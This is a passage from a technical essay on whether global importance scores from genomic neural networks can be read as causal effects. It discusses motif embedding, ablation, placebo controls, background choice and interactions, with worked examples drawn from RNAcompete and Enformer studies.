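If nobody can repeat the random choices, each run of the model shows only one potential outcome, as in a trial. The noise must then be unrelated to whether the sequence contains the pattern. If a researcher ran all the backgrounds on Monday and all the sequences with the pattern on Tuesday, and someone updated the model overnight, the difference in means would include the effect of the update. Running the sequences in random order would prevent this bias.

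Positivity holds because the researcher can write the pattern into any background. Consistency holds if the treatment is defined as writing specific letters at specific positions, but "having the pattern" may be too vague to count as one treatment.

### Scores from observed data

Ignorability matters a great deal if the researcher computes the score from measurements of existing sequences. Suppose that these sequences come from nature. $M$ is 1 if a sequence contains a certain motif and 0 otherwise, $C$ does the same for another feature of the sequence, and the measured outcome is

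$$y = M + 2C.$$

Feature $C$ occurs in 80% of the sequences with the motif and in 20% of those without it. Two binding sites that often appear together in a genome could show this pattern.

Sequences with the motif have a mean outcome of $1+2\times0.8=2.6$, and sequences without it have a mean of $2\times0.2=0.4$. The raw difference is 2.2. But the motif adds only 1 to any sequence, and the other 1.2 comes from $C$. (Koo and colleagues' definition subtracts the mean of all sequences, not only of those without the motif. For a rare motif this makes almost no difference.)

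The two groups are not exchangeable, because without the motif, the sequences that now have it would average 1.6, compared with 0.4 for the others. The treatment effects are exchangeable, since the effect is 1 in every sequence, but exchangeable effects are not enough to justify comparing group means.

Now suppose a network has learned the rule exactly, so $f=M+2C$. Embedding the motif in a background that lacks it leaves $C$ unchanged and raises the prediction by 1, so the importance score is 1, with no contribution from $C$.

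Embedding the motif while leaving everything else unchanged removes the contribution of $C$. Using predictions instead of measurements would not have been enough, because comparing this network's mean predictions for existing sequences with and without the motif would again give 2.2.

The measurements give the same answer when we compare sequences that match on $C$. Among sequences with $C$, the mean outcome is 3 with the motif and 2 without it. Among sequences without $C$, the means are 1 and 0. The motif is ignorable given $C$, so averaging the two differences, weighted by how common $C$ is, gives the motif's effect, which is 1. A network that has learned the mean outcome for every sequence provides all such comparisons, and averaging them over backgrounds applies the weights.

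Ignorability matters when a researcher wants to read the score as a real effect. Whether it holds then depends on how the training sequences came to contain the motif, which causes outside the sequence may have influenced. How the researcher embeds the motif does not affect this.

The network also has to learn the right rule, and the data may not allow this. If $C$ occurred in every sequence with the motif and in no others, the outcome would always be 3 or 0. The functions $M+2C$, $3M$ and $3C$ would all fit perfectly, but embedding the motif alone would give scores of 1, 3 and 0, respectively. Positivity fails in these data because no sequence has the motif without $C$. It still holds in the computation, where the researcher can write any letters into a sequence, so the computation does not reveal the problem.

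A simple model that cannot detect $C$ would fail in another way. Its best prediction for the original data is $0.4+2.2M$, so its importance score for the motif would be 2.2. That score correctly measures the motif's effect on the model's prediction, but it is more than twice the motif's real effect.

The RNAcompete pool has hundreds of different surroundings for each six-letter pattern, so a correlation as strong as the one between $M$ and $C$ is much less likely there than in a genome.

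### When association and causation have the same null

In Lemma 3, Raskutti and colleagues prove a result about when a lack of association means a lack of effect. A feature $X_j$ satisfies the marginal statistical null if it is independent of the outcome $Y$. It satisfies the causal null if setting it to different values does not change the distribution of $Y$. In general, a feature can satisfy either null without satisfying the other.

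Let $Y^{x}$ be the potential outcome when an experimenter sets $X_j$ to $x$. The lemma assumes consistency, positivity and randomisation. Randomisation here means that $Y^{x}$ is independent of $X_j$ for every value $x$ under consideration. Raskutti and colleagues also call this condition exchangeability and define it for the potential outcomes, not the effects. Under these three conditions, the two nulls are equivalent.

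The proof applies consistency and then randomisation, as in the derivation for a trial, but to the probability of any set $A$ of possible outcomes:

$$P(Y\in A \mid X_j=x) = P(Y^{x}\in A \mid X_j=x) = P(Y^{x}\in A).$$

If the left side is the same for every $x$, then so is the right side, and vice versa.

This proves more than the lemma states. The observed and interventional distributions are equal at every value of $x$, so an association is always the same size as the effect, not just zero when the effect is zero.

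Without randomisation, the null hypothesis of no effect can hold when the null of no association fails, and vice versa. If the outcome in the earlier example were $y=2C$, the motif would have no effect, but the raw difference would still be 1.2. Now suppose that a protein binds a sequence if it contains exactly one of $M$ and $C$. Of the sequences with the motif, the protein binds the 20% that lack $C$. Of the sequences without the motif, it binds the 20% that have $C$. The motif is therefore independent of binding, but adding it to the sequences that lack it would raise the share that the protein binds from 20% to 80%.

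Raskutti and colleagues discuss the lemma in connection with experiments that knock down genes and record the cell's response, where researchers typically assume that the conditions hold. The lemma would also apply to a network's predictions if a researcher tossed a coin for each background to decide whether to embed the pattern, but the paired calculation makes the coin toss unnecessary. For binding measured in natural sequences, randomisation is the doubtful assumption, and the effect may be large even when the association is small.

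### Causal effects within a network

The better justification for calling the score causal comes from work on neural networks in general. Koo and Ploenzke took their causal definitions from *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), which treats a network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes. A network already has this form, because it computes the values in each layer from those in the layer below. Substituting each layer's equations into the next layer's removes the hidden layers and leaves the output as a function of the inputs.

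For one input vector $x$, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual causal effect of setting input $i$ to a value $\alpha$ as

$$\text{ICE} = f(x \text{ with } x_i=\alpha) - f(x).$$

In a global importance analysis, the local effect is an individual causal effect for several letters at once. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the term the same way, to mean the change in output after an increase in one input.

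An individual effect can depend heavily on the other inputs. If $f(a,b)=ab$, raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when $b=5$ and 100 when $b=100$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore average over the other inputs to get the average causal effect,

$$\text{ACE} = E[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] - \text{baseline}.$$

Judea Pearl's notation $do(x_i=\alpha)$ means that somebody sets $x_i$ to $\alpha$, rather than observing that value. Their baseline is the mean of the first term over all values of $\alpha$, which they assume are equally likely unless there is better information.

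Koo and Ploenzke replaced this baseline with the mean prediction for unedited sequences. Suppose the mean prediction is 2 when a researcher writes A at some position and 0 for any of the other three letters. If the four letters are equally likely, the baseline is 0.5 and A has an average causal effect of 1.5. If 70% of the unedited sequences already have A there, and its effect doesn't depend on the letters at other positions, Koo and Ploenzke's baseline is 1.4 and the effect is 0.6. Both numbers are causal, but the first compares A with an equal mix of the four letters and the second with the mix in the unedited sequences.

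To calculate the average effect, one sets $x_i$ to $\alpha$, draws the other inputs from the data and averages the outputs. This is valid if the inputs do not cause one another, since setting $x_i$ then does not change the distribution of the others. The inputs may still share a hidden cause. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that somebody with a paintbrush could change one without changing the next. Writing UGCAUG into a 41-letter sequence likewise does not change the other 35 letters.

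*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) considers inputs that cause one another. For example, a model of creditworthiness might use education and income, and more education may lead to a higher income. The total effect of education on the output is then its direct effect, with income held at its baseline value, plus its indirect effect through income. Editing a string of letters has no such indirect effect.

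Networks that feed their outputs back in as inputs are different because a change at one moment alters the later inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained one to predict an aircraft's path, using each prediction as an input for the next moment. After changing an input, they had to run the network forward again from that point.

Another of their experiments shows how much a model effect can differ from the effect in the system that generated the data. They created artificial sequences whose class depended only on the first three values, and trained a small recurrent network that classified them with 98.9% accuracy. The average causal effect of the third value was zero, which looked like a mistake. They then replaced one value at a time with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first value changed the predicted class of 1,956 sequences, replacing the second changed 9,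 and replacing the third changed none. The network did not use the third value, even though it helped determine the real class.

### Inputs and the features they represent

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish an algorithm's inputs from the real features those inputs represent. The two normally have the same values because somebody measures an object and enters the results. An intervention on the algorithm changes an input but leaves the object as it was. Janzing and colleagues stress that the outcome of such an intervention is the algorithm's output, not a property of the outside world.

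For RBFOX1, the real feature is a stretch of an RNA molecule, and the model's input is a string of letters. Embedding UGCAUG changes the string. A chemist would have to make a new molecule to change the real feature, and only a measurement on that molecule would show the real effect.

The direction of causation may even differ between a model and the system it describes. Suppose an algorithm predicts a disease from a patient's symptoms. Entering a different symptom changes the predicted disease, so the symptom is a cause of the prediction. In the patient, however, the disease caused the symptom, and relieving the symptom may not affect the disease. Janzing and colleagues don't see this as an obstacle to explaining the algorithm, because the only causal fact they need is that its inputs cause its output.

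They applied the distinction between observing and setting an input to Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The calculation requires the expected output when only some inputs are known, and researchers disagreed about how to average over the rest. Consider $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The output does not depend on $x_2$. But *observing* $x_2=1$ implies that $x_1=1$, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and averaging in this way gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of 0.25. *Setting* $x_2$ to 1 does not change $x_1$, so the expected output stays at 0.5 and $x_2$ correctly gets a value of zero.

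Janzing and colleagues conclude that the remaining inputs should be drawn from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the known inputs. Researchers computing a global importance score do the same when they embed the motif in backgrounds drawn without regard to it. Comparing predictions for natural sequences with and without the motif is observational because it conditions on the motif, which is why it gave 2.2 in the earlier example.

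*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replies with a method that uses causal relationships between the real features. It reserves the term "causal" for Shapley values computed this way and calls values that explain only the algorithm "interventional". In this terminology, a global importance score is interventional.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the effect of changing a model's input "inherently association". Their example is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. This is compatible with Janzing and colleagues' view because the two papers are about different outcomes. Janzing and colleagues are concerned with the model's output, which the sales figure does cause. Cheng and colleagues are concerned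 with the real-world outcome, here drownings, and for that purpose the model only summarizes associations in its training data.

They also give conditions under which the average effect of changing an input is nonzero if and only if the real feature is a direct cause of the real outcome:

- the model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the inputs exactly;
- the data have no unobserved variables;
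- none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome;
- the data are faithful to the causal structure, meaning that variables are independent only where that structure makes them so.

These conditions are demanding, and none of them concerns how the researcher changes the input, so randomizing those changes would not help satisfy them.

The theorem's claim about zero effects also seems too strong. Suppose half of all sequences have $C$, and the protein binds only sequences with exactly one of $M$ and $C$. Adding $M$ then creates binding in the half without $C$ and destroys it in the half with $C$, so the average effect is zero even though $M$ directly causes binding. Faithfulness does not exclude this case if $M$ and $C$ are correlated. The local effects are all $+1$ or $-1$, so they would reveal that $M$ affects binding.

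## What changes when a pattern is embedded or removed

Consistency holds for a precise edit, such as writing UGCAUG at positions 18 to 23, so the score is the average effect of that edit on the network's prediction. Researchers usually want to draw the more general conclusion that the motif raises the prediction. This requires the edit to change the prediction only through the motif, a condition statisticians call an exclusion restriction. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) describes consistency as fundamentally a condition of this kind and warns that what investigators randomly assign "may not be precisely the treatment". Likewise, an edit may not be precisely the motif that researchers want to study.

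How vague a treatment is depends partly on the outcome. Hernán and Robins contrast the effect of obesity on heart attacks with its effect on getting a job interview when the employer has seen only a CV and a photograph. Diet and exercise can affect the heart by routes other than weight, but the employer reacts only to how heavy the applicant looks, so the cause of the weight gain may be irrelevant. A network's only input is the string of letters, so the model effect doesn't depend on how the letters got there, though it does depend on what else changed in the string.

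### By-products of an edit

Embedding UGCAUG replaces six letters of the background. If the background had a useful site there, the edit destroys it, and the local effect is the gain from the new motif minus the loss of the old site.

The edit also creates new words where the pattern meets the background. Suppose the five letters before the pattern are CCAGA and the five after it are UAGCC. The edited stretch is then

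$$\text{CCAGA}\;\text{UGCAUG}\;\text{UAGCC}.$$

Eleven overlapping six-letter windows include at least one of the edited positions, from CCAGAU on the left to GUAGCC on the right. One is the pattern itself, UGCAUG. The other ten are by-products that each contain one to five letters of the pattern. Randomising the backgrounds varies the other letters in these ten windows, but the parts of the pattern remain. If a network responded to GCAUG and ignored the letter before it, UGCAUG would still get a high score.

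Embedding a motif sometimes creates a second copy of it. UGCAUG begins and ends with UG, so if the next four letters of the background are CAUG, the edit produces UGCAUGCAUG, which contains the motif twice. The same happens if the four letters before the motif are UGCA. About 0.8% of uniformly random backgrounds meet one of these conditions.

Some patterns change the overall composition of the sequence. In a 41-letter background where half the letters are G or C, GCGCGC replaces six letters, of which three on average are G or C, so it raises the GC content by $3/41$, or about 7 percentage points. UGCAUG contains three Gs and Cs, so it leaves the average unchanged. Koo and colleagues studied the unexplained response to G and C by embedding GCGCGC near either end of an RNA that had a motif at its centre. They also embedded it without the motif, as a control. This shows whether GCGCGC has an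 effect of its own, but it doesn't distinguish a response to this particular string from a response to GC content in general.

In RNA, an edit can also change how the molecule folds, because A pairs with U and G with C when the strand bends back on itself. For the protein VTS1, which binds its motif best in the loop of a hairpin, Koo and colleagues designed backgrounds in which positions 6 to 16 pair with positions 23 to 33 to form a stem. Overwriting six letters on only one side of such a stem would break 4.5 of the 11 pairs on average, because each new letter would match its old partner about a quarter of the time. ResidualBind had apparently learned to recognise hairpins from the letters alone, so broken pairs could change its prediction.

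### Versions of a treatment

A binding motif is usually a family of similar words that can occur at many positions and, in double-stranded DNA, in either orientation. "Adding the motif" is then like "having surgery" when several surgeons might operate. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, handle such cases by giving the potential outcome a second argument. $Y(a,k)$ is the outcome under treatment $a$ when the unit receives version $k$ of it, for example surgery by surgeon $k$. The version is harmless if

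$$Y(a,k)=Y(a,k') \quad\text{for all versions } k \text{ and } k'.$$

This condition is called treatment-variation irrelevance. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) mentions an earlier proposal to count different starting times as versions of a treatment too. In a sequence, the counterpart of starting time is the position of a motif.

In medicine, researchers largely rely on judgment to decide whether the condition holds. Hernán and Robins note that nobody specifies whether people in an exercise study should run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though future research might prove them wrong. With a network, a researcher can test the condition by embedding the motif at every position. The condition probably fails for most motifs. In the RBFOX1 network, for example, UGCAUG scored higher than its imperfect versions.

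One response is to treat every version as a separate treatment and report a separate score for each. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that this is not always what people need. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon wants to know the average result over the surgeons who might operate. The corresponding score for a motif is

$$I = \sum_k p_k I_k,$$

where $I_k$ is the global importance of version $k$ and $p_k$ is how often the researcher uses it. Suppose the perfect spelling has an importance of 1.2 and an imperfect one has 0.3. If a fifth of the embedded sites are perfect, the motif's score is $0.2\times1.2+0.8\times0.3=0.48$. If half are perfect, it is 0.75. The network is the same in both cases, so a score for "the motif" means little unless the researcher also reports the mix of versions.

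*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) makes the same point about "starting breastfeeding", which has different versions because some mothers continue for three months and others stop sooner. The average effect of starting applies only in settings with the same mix of versions as the study. For a motif, a researcher who wants to know about real binding sites would naturally use the distribution of spellings and positions found in those sites.

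VanderWeele and Hernán also give an example in which the averaged effect is hard to interpret. In data on 229 older adults, they split a loneliness score (range 20 to 80) at 35. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, depression and other covariates, the lonelier group scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point depression scale. If there is no unmeasured confounding, this difference estimates the result of a trial that gives each person in one arm a random draw from the loneliness levels above 35, and each person in the other arm a random draw from the rest. No one could realistically run that trial, but the equivalent is easy with sequences. *inMOTIFin* draws spellings at random from a motif's letter frequencies, and can also draw the position and orientation from distributions that the user sets.

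The draws should not depend on the background unless the researcher intends them to. Choosing the best position for each background gives a legitimate causal effect, but it is the effect of placing the motif at an optimised position, which will be larger than the effect of placing it at random.

Another option is to report two results. *Causal Inference with Two Versions of Treatment* (2017) proposes giving the usual confidence interval and a second one that allows for versions with different effects. If only one interval includes zero, for instance, the conclusion depends on the assumption that versions do not matter. A researcher could likewise report the score for UGCAUG at the centre and the range of scores for other spellings and positions.

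Judea Pearl argues on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), that consistency is not an assumption but a theorem that follows from the definition of a counterfactual. In his view, counterfactuals appear inconsistent only when people confuse a condition, such as a certain body weight, with the intervention that brings it about. Practical interventions often have side effects, which he would handle in estimation. This dispute makes little difference to an importance score, because the researcher still has to find out how much the ten extra words contribute, whether they are called a failure of consistency or a side effect.

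### The unedited control

The comparison sequences in a global importance analysis are the sampled backgrounds, unmodified, and some of them already contain the pattern. A six-letter word can begin at 36 positions in a 41-letter sequence, so a uniformly random sequence of that length has a probability of about $36/4096$, or 0.9%, of containing a given word.

That is small enough to ignore here, but the probability grows with sequence length. It is about 40% in a random sequence of 2,114 letters, the input length of one widely used model of DNA accessibility. If one copy of a pattern raises the prediction by 1 and further copies add nothing, the pattern's score in such backgrounds would be only about 0.6.

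Imperfect copies are much more common. There are 135 six-letter words that differ from UGCAUG in exactly two letters, and a random 41-letter background contains 1.2 of them on average. One of these words, AGAAUG, raised the RBFOX1 network's predictions. The unedited arm therefore represents a typical sequence, including any weak sites it has, and the score measures what another copy adds.

To compare one copy of a pattern with none, a researcher can search the background sequences for existing copies and overwrite them, which *inMOTIFin* can do automatically. But this edits the control sequences, which has by-products of its own, and it measures a different effect from the one Koo and colleagues defined. For short random backgrounds, leaving the control sequences unedited is simpler and loses almost nothing.

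### Embedding and ablation

Embedding tests whether a pattern is sufficient to change the prediction in the chosen backgrounds. Ablation, which removes a pattern from sequences that contain it, tests whether the pattern is necessary for the prediction they already have. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose that a network's prediction depends on two sites, $A$ and $B$, in one of three ways:

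| The network's rule | Rise when $A$ is embedded in a sequence with neither site | Fall when $A$ is ablated from a sequence with both sites |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each site | 1 | 1 |
| One point if either site is present | 1 | 0 |
| One point only if both are present | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, ablation misses the effect of $A$ because $B$ can replace it. In the third row, embedding misses it because $A$ does nothing without $B$. Running both tests is therefore more informative than running either one on more sequences.

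Embedding and ablation also concern different populations. Embedding gives an average over all the backgrounds, while ablation concerns only sequences that already have the motif, which makes it closer to what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. VanderWeele and Hernán show how to estimate that effect when the treatment has many versions, provided that the control has only one. Ablation usually fails this requirement, because any of 4,095 other six-letter sequences could replace UGCAUG.

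Researchers choose among these replacements in several ways. Shuffling the motif's own letters preserves the composition but may leave part of the motif intact. Random letters avoid favouring any one replacement, but each has a one-in-four chance of matching the letter it replaces. About 4% of random replacements for UGCAUG differ from it in two letters or fewer, so averaging over many draws is best. A third method aims for a neutral control by using attributions to find the letter at each position that least influences the prediction. However, the choice depends on the network under study, and letters that are neutral one at a time may form an influential sequence together.

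If a model predicts 2.0 for an intact sequence, shuffling the motif might lower the prediction to 1.2, replacing it with random letters to 1.0 on average, and replacing it with the least influential letters to 0.9. The effect of removing the motif is then 0.8, 1.0 or 1.1, and each value is correct for the edit that produced it. Laboratory experiments are needed to tell whether any of them matches the effect of destroying the site in a living cell.

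### Embedding and ablation in a study of human development

Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*. They measured DNA accessibility and gene expression in 817,740 fetal cells from 12 organs, and trained networks to predict accessibility from 2,114 letters of DNA. They kept five networks, called folds, for each of 189 cell types. For each fold, they left different chromosomes out of the training data to use for testing.

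From these networks they extracted 508 motifs, more than half of which were composites of two simpler ones. To test whether the two parts of a composite reinforce each other, they examined 138 pairs. For each pair they drew 100 backgrounds from inaccessible parts of the genome whose GC content matched that of accessible regions. They then wrote the two motifs into the middle of each background in every orientation and at every distance from 0 to 200 letters. Two different motifs have four distinct orientations, which gives 804 arrangements. With 100 backgrounds and five folds, one such pair required 402,000 predictions, plus those for each motif alone and for the unedited backgrounds.

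The predictions were natural logarithms of read counts, a measure of accessibility. A pair's synergy is its joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects, as in the additivity test for copies of UGCAUG. Liu and colleagues required a synergy above 0.15, which corresponds to about 16% more reads than expected, and an adjusted p-value below 0.001. Of the 138 pairs, 67 met both thresholds, and 48 of those strongly preferred a particular spacing and orientation. One pair worked best with a gap of five letters, the same arrangement that X-ray crystallography had shown for the two proteins bound together.

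Liu and colleagues tested each pair for synergy at the arrangement with the largest average effect, apparently in the same backgrounds they used to pick that arrangement, so the estimates are probably somewhat too high. This selection is unlikely to explain the main finding, though, because the bias should have appeared everywhere, and only 8.9% of the combinations showed synergy when they repeated the search for all the pairs in all 189 cell types.

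Liu and colleagues also checked for by-products of the edits, using attributions for the edited sequences to see whether the inserted letters drove the prediction. In 18 of the 138 pairs (13%), they did not, and the team left those pairs unclassified. The edit had a real effect in these cases, but the inserted motifs did not explain it. This check can catch an effect that comes from neighbouring letters, but it would probably miss one that comes from the inserted letters for the wrong reason, such as a change in GC content.

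They ran the ablations on the networks for one cell type, heart fibroblasts. They sampled 1,000 occurrences of each selected motif, 250 from each quartile of match quality, and replaced every letter in them with the least influential alternative. Removing motifs that the networks associated with accessible DNA lowered the predictions. Removing motifs with a negative influence, of which they had found 15, raised the predictions slightly.

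The directions are as expected, but the test was not very demanding. The occurrences were selected because attributions had already identified them as influential, and attributions also determined the replacement letters. The result mainly confirms that two ways of analyzing the same networks agree.

### Placebo patterns and other controls

A more general way to deal with by-products is to embed a placebo, a pattern that involves a similar edit but lacks the motif. The placebo is usually the motif's letters in scrambled order, like the shuffled TATA box that Klie and colleagues used. For UGCAUG, it could be GUGUCA.

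Suppose that embedding UGCAUG raises the average prediction by 1.20 and embedding GUGUCA at the same position in the same backgrounds raises it by 0.15. The placebo-corrected score is

$$1.20-0.15=1.05.$$

The predictions for the unedited backgrounds cancel in this subtraction. If $x_n^{\pi,i}$ is the $n$th background with the placebo at position $i$, the corrected score is

$$\hat I_{\text{corr}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f(x_n^{\phi,i})-f(x_n^{\pi,i})\right].$$

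It compares two edits that erase the same letters and leave the sequence with the same composition, so neither the erased letters nor a change in composition can contribute to the difference. The standard error should come from the spread of the differences in brackets.

The correction depends on the choice of placebo. Any one of the 179 other arrangements of UGCAUG's letters might be a weak binding site or otherwise influence the network, so averaging over a few dozen is safer than relying on one. Thirteen of them differ from UGCAUG only by a swap of two letters and should be left out, because they may still work as imperfect motifs, and subtracting their effect would then make the corrected score too low. Counting mismatches does not catch every problem. GCAUGU differs from UGCAUG at all six positions, but if the letter just before it is a U, as it is in a quarter of random backgrounds,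 the sequence contains UGCAUG one place to the left. The researcher should therefore search the edited sequences for the motif, not just the list of placebos.

Even a good placebo does not control for the ten words at the joins, because those around UGCAUG differ from those around GUGUCA. It also does not equalise folding or the frequency of neighbouring letter pairs. One partial check is to redraw the five letters on either side of the pattern, which complete all ten words, while keeping the rest of each background fixed. If the local effect changes a lot, the flanks matter, but even if it barely changes, fragments such as GCAUG may still contribute because they are present whatever the flanks are. Changing one letter of the pattern at a time is a better test for these fragments.

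Repeating the comparison at several positions tests whether the corrected score depends on the pattern's position. The researcher has to put the placebo at the same positions, since any edit near the end of the RNA may change the prediction.

Finally, the placebo has to suit the hypothesis. Scrambling GCGCGC keeps all of its Gs and Cs, so if a network responds to GC content, the pattern and the placebo will have similar effects and the corrected score will be close to zero. That score would be right for a hypothesis about the word GCGCGC, but if the hypothesis is about GC content, the composition is the treatment and the placebo should be a pattern with an average share of Gs and Cs.

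## Choosing the background sequences

The background sequences are the trial's population, so choosing them is part of defining the effect. If the researcher draws backgrounds from a distribution $D$, the global importance of a pattern $\phi$ at position $i$ is

$$I_D = E_{x\sim D}\left[f(x^{\phi,i}) - f(x)\right].$$

Changing the backgrounds $D$ changes the quantity that the score measures, so two scores computed with different $D$ can both be correct. Unlike an investigator recruiting patients, a researcher can invent the backgrounds, and some may be unlike anything in the training data.

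Koo and colleagues recommend backgrounds that represent the observed data and minimise distribution shift, meaning a difference between the sequences in the analysis and those in the training data. A perfect imitation would require knowing every dependence between letters, so each practical method keeps some properties of the data and loses others:

| Backgrounds | What they preserve | What they destroy |
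|---|---|---|
| Profile: each letter drawn independently from the frequencies at its position | Average letter frequencies at each position | Motifs, neighbouring pairs, differences in composition between sequences |
| Random shuffles of real sequences | Each sequence's letter counts | Preferences for particular positions, and all order |
| Dinucleotide shuffles of real sequences | Letter counts and counts of neighbouring pairs | Preferences for particular positions, and most longer patterns |
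| Real sequences from one quartile of measured scores | Everything in those sequences | Nothing, though one quartile may not represent the rest |
| Real sequences from the negative class | Everything in those sequences | Nothing, though patterns typical of the positive class are rare |

Sampling from a profile can lose the differences in composition between real sequences. Suppose half of the real sequences are 70% G and C and the other half are 30%. The average is 50% at every position, so fewer than 1% of 41-letter sequences drawn from the profile would reach 70%. Shuffling real sequences avoids this problem because each shuffle keeps the composition of its original.

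Unlike an ordinary shuffle, a dinucleotide shuffle preserves the number of times each pair of adjacent letters occurs. ACAGAT contains the pairs AC, CA, AG, GA and AT. A dinucleotide shuffle could turn it into AGACAT, which has the same five pairs in another order. An ordinary shuffle could also produce TAAGCA, which has the pairs TA, AA and GC instead of AC, GA and AT. In human DNA, C is followed by G much less often than the frequencies of the two letters would suggest, so an ordinary shuffle creates many extra CG pairs, and a network may respond to them.

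Negative-class sequences can serve as backgrounds when a model classifies sequences, for example as bound or unbound by a protein. Koo and colleagues suggest them for data on protein binding in living cells. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed this approach in *TSPTFBS 2.0*, with networks for 389 plant proteins. They embedded the best match to each motif in 1,000 negative sequences, at five positions in turn, and averaged the changes in predicted binding probability. A good classifier gives negative sequences a probability close to zero, so these backgrounds are suitable for finding patterns that increase binding but would barely reveal a pattern that reduces it.

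### Seven background models for RNAcompete

Koo and colleagues compared seven background models, with 1,000 sequences from each: the profile, the two kinds of shuffle, and real sequences from each quartile of binding scores. They used the profile for their main results because certain letters were slightly more common near one end of the RNAs. They then used all seven models to repeat the test of one, two and three copies of UGCAUG, as well as the analyses of the response to G and C for three proteins and of RNA structure for VTS1, and reached the same conclusions each time.

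Their explanation is that the RNAcompete sequences are diverse by design, so any random model works well. A rough calculation supports this. Even if all of the 0.9% or so of random RNAs that contain UGCAUG were in the top quartile for RBFOX1, they would make up only about 3.5% of it. The real sequences with the highest binding scores therefore mostly lack the perfect motif, and the seven background models are more alike than one would expect from their names.

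The networks' largely additive response to binding sites probably helped too, because a pattern that adds the same amount to every prediction gets the same score whatever else the backgrounds contain. The agreement is good evidence that the RNAcompete results don't depend on the choice of background, but weak evidence that the choice is unimportant for other data. In a genome, for example, the most strongly bound sequences may nearly all contain the motif, often with other sites nearby. Koo and colleagues advise researchers to test several background models.

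### How averages mislead when patterns interact

Consider again a rule under which the output is 1 if a sequence contains exactly one of $M$ and $C$, and 0 otherwise, so that embedding $M$ adds 1 without $C$ and subtracts 1 with it. If none of the backgrounds contains $M$ and a share $q$ contains $C$, the score for $M$ is

$$I = (1-q)\times 1 + q\times(-1) = 1-2q.$$

With the same network and the same edit, the score is 0 when half of the backgrounds contain $C$, 0.8 when 10% do, and $-0.8$ when 90% do.

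More generally, if embedding $M$ adds $b$ in backgrounds without $C$ and $b+d$ in backgrounds with it, the score is $b+dq$. Reporting both effects lets readers calculate the score for any mix of backgrounds, which they can't do from the average alone.

Comparing how often patterns occur in real sequences isn't enough to tell whether they interact. Cheng, Liu and colleagues found two motifs together in 4.1% of the sequences that a maize protein binds and in only 0.063% of the negative sequences, and took this as a sign of a functional interaction. But one motif was present in 46.4% of the bound sequences and the other in 10.0%, so if they occurred independently, both would be present in 4.6%. The difference from the negative sequences could arise because each motif is common in bound sequences. Embedding the motifs separately and together, as in the earlier test of additivity, would show whether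 they interact in the network's predictions.

#### The same motif in a loop and in a stem

RNA structure provides a real case of interaction. The protein VTS1 binds strongly to hairpins containing CNGG, where N is any letter. Koo and colleagues trained ResidualBind on an RNAcompete dataset from 2009 that includes RNAs designed to form hairpins. VTS1's motif appeared in some RNAs with high binding scores and some with low ones. In the examples they examined, structure-prediction software placed the motif in the loop of a hairpin when binding was strong and in the stem when it was weak.

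ResidualBind received only the sequence, but it predicted these examples accurately. Adding the predicted structure as an input raised the correlation with measured binding for VTS1 only from 0.698 to 0.707, which suggested that the network had already learned something about structure from the sequence.

To test this, they embedded GCUGGC in the loop of some of the synthetic hairpins described earlier and in the stem of others. The loop has six letters, the same length as the pattern. They also embedded the pattern at the same positions in random RNAs. Predicted binding was highest when the pattern was in the hairpin loop. The random RNAs are an important control because, without them, the result could just mean that the network predicts stronger binding for any pattern near the middle of the sequence.

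Few random RNAs form a hairpin around a given position. An analysis using only random backgrounds would therefore have given the motif a smaller score and missed the main reason its effect varies.

#### Changing the surroundings of a gene

The surrounding DNA can matter even more in longer sequences. *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics* (Toneyan and Koo, 2023 preprint) introduced a set of tests called CREME and applied it to Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity and other measurements from about 400,000 letters of DNA.

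The context dependence test used 4,527 sequences, each centred on the starting point of an active gene. It kept the central 5,000 letters of each sequence, replaced the rest with a dinucleotide shuffle, and averaged the predictions over ten shuffles. The predicted activity usually fell, but it rose for some genes and hardly changed for others.

Toneyan and Koo attribute the drops to the loss of enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. This is plausible, but the test shuffles almost 99% of the input, so part of the effect could come from surrounding sequence that doesn't resemble real genomic DNA.

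Their context swap test is more convincing on this point because it uses real surroundings. They selected 152 genes whose surroundings increased activity, 40 whose surroundings were neutral and 11 whose surroundings reduced it. They then moved the central 5,000 letters of each gene into the surroundings of others. Genes from neutral surroundings mostly stayed active in any surroundings, which makes biological sense because about half of them were housekeeping genes, which most cells need all the time. Genes from enhancing surroundings lost half their activity on average even in another gene's enhancing surroundings, and more elsewhere. The 11 genes from silencing surroundings became much more active outside them, though 11 is a small sample.

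Another CREME test shows how an average can hide interactions. For the 152 sequences with enhancing surroundings, Toneyan and Koo shuffled several 5,000-letter pieces at once and compared the result with the sum of the pieces' separate effects. The effects were roughly additive on average, but only 65 of the sequences fell into the additive group. In 59, the enhancers were redundant, so shuffling one had little effect while the others remained. In the other 28, the enhancers depended on each other, so the separate effects added up to more than the joint effect. These two departures from additivity have opposite signs and partly cancel in the average.

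### Combinations absent from the training data

A network returns a prediction for any string of letters, so a failure of positivity in its training data is easy to miss. The training data may contain no examples with a similar combination of features, in which case the prediction is an extrapolation.

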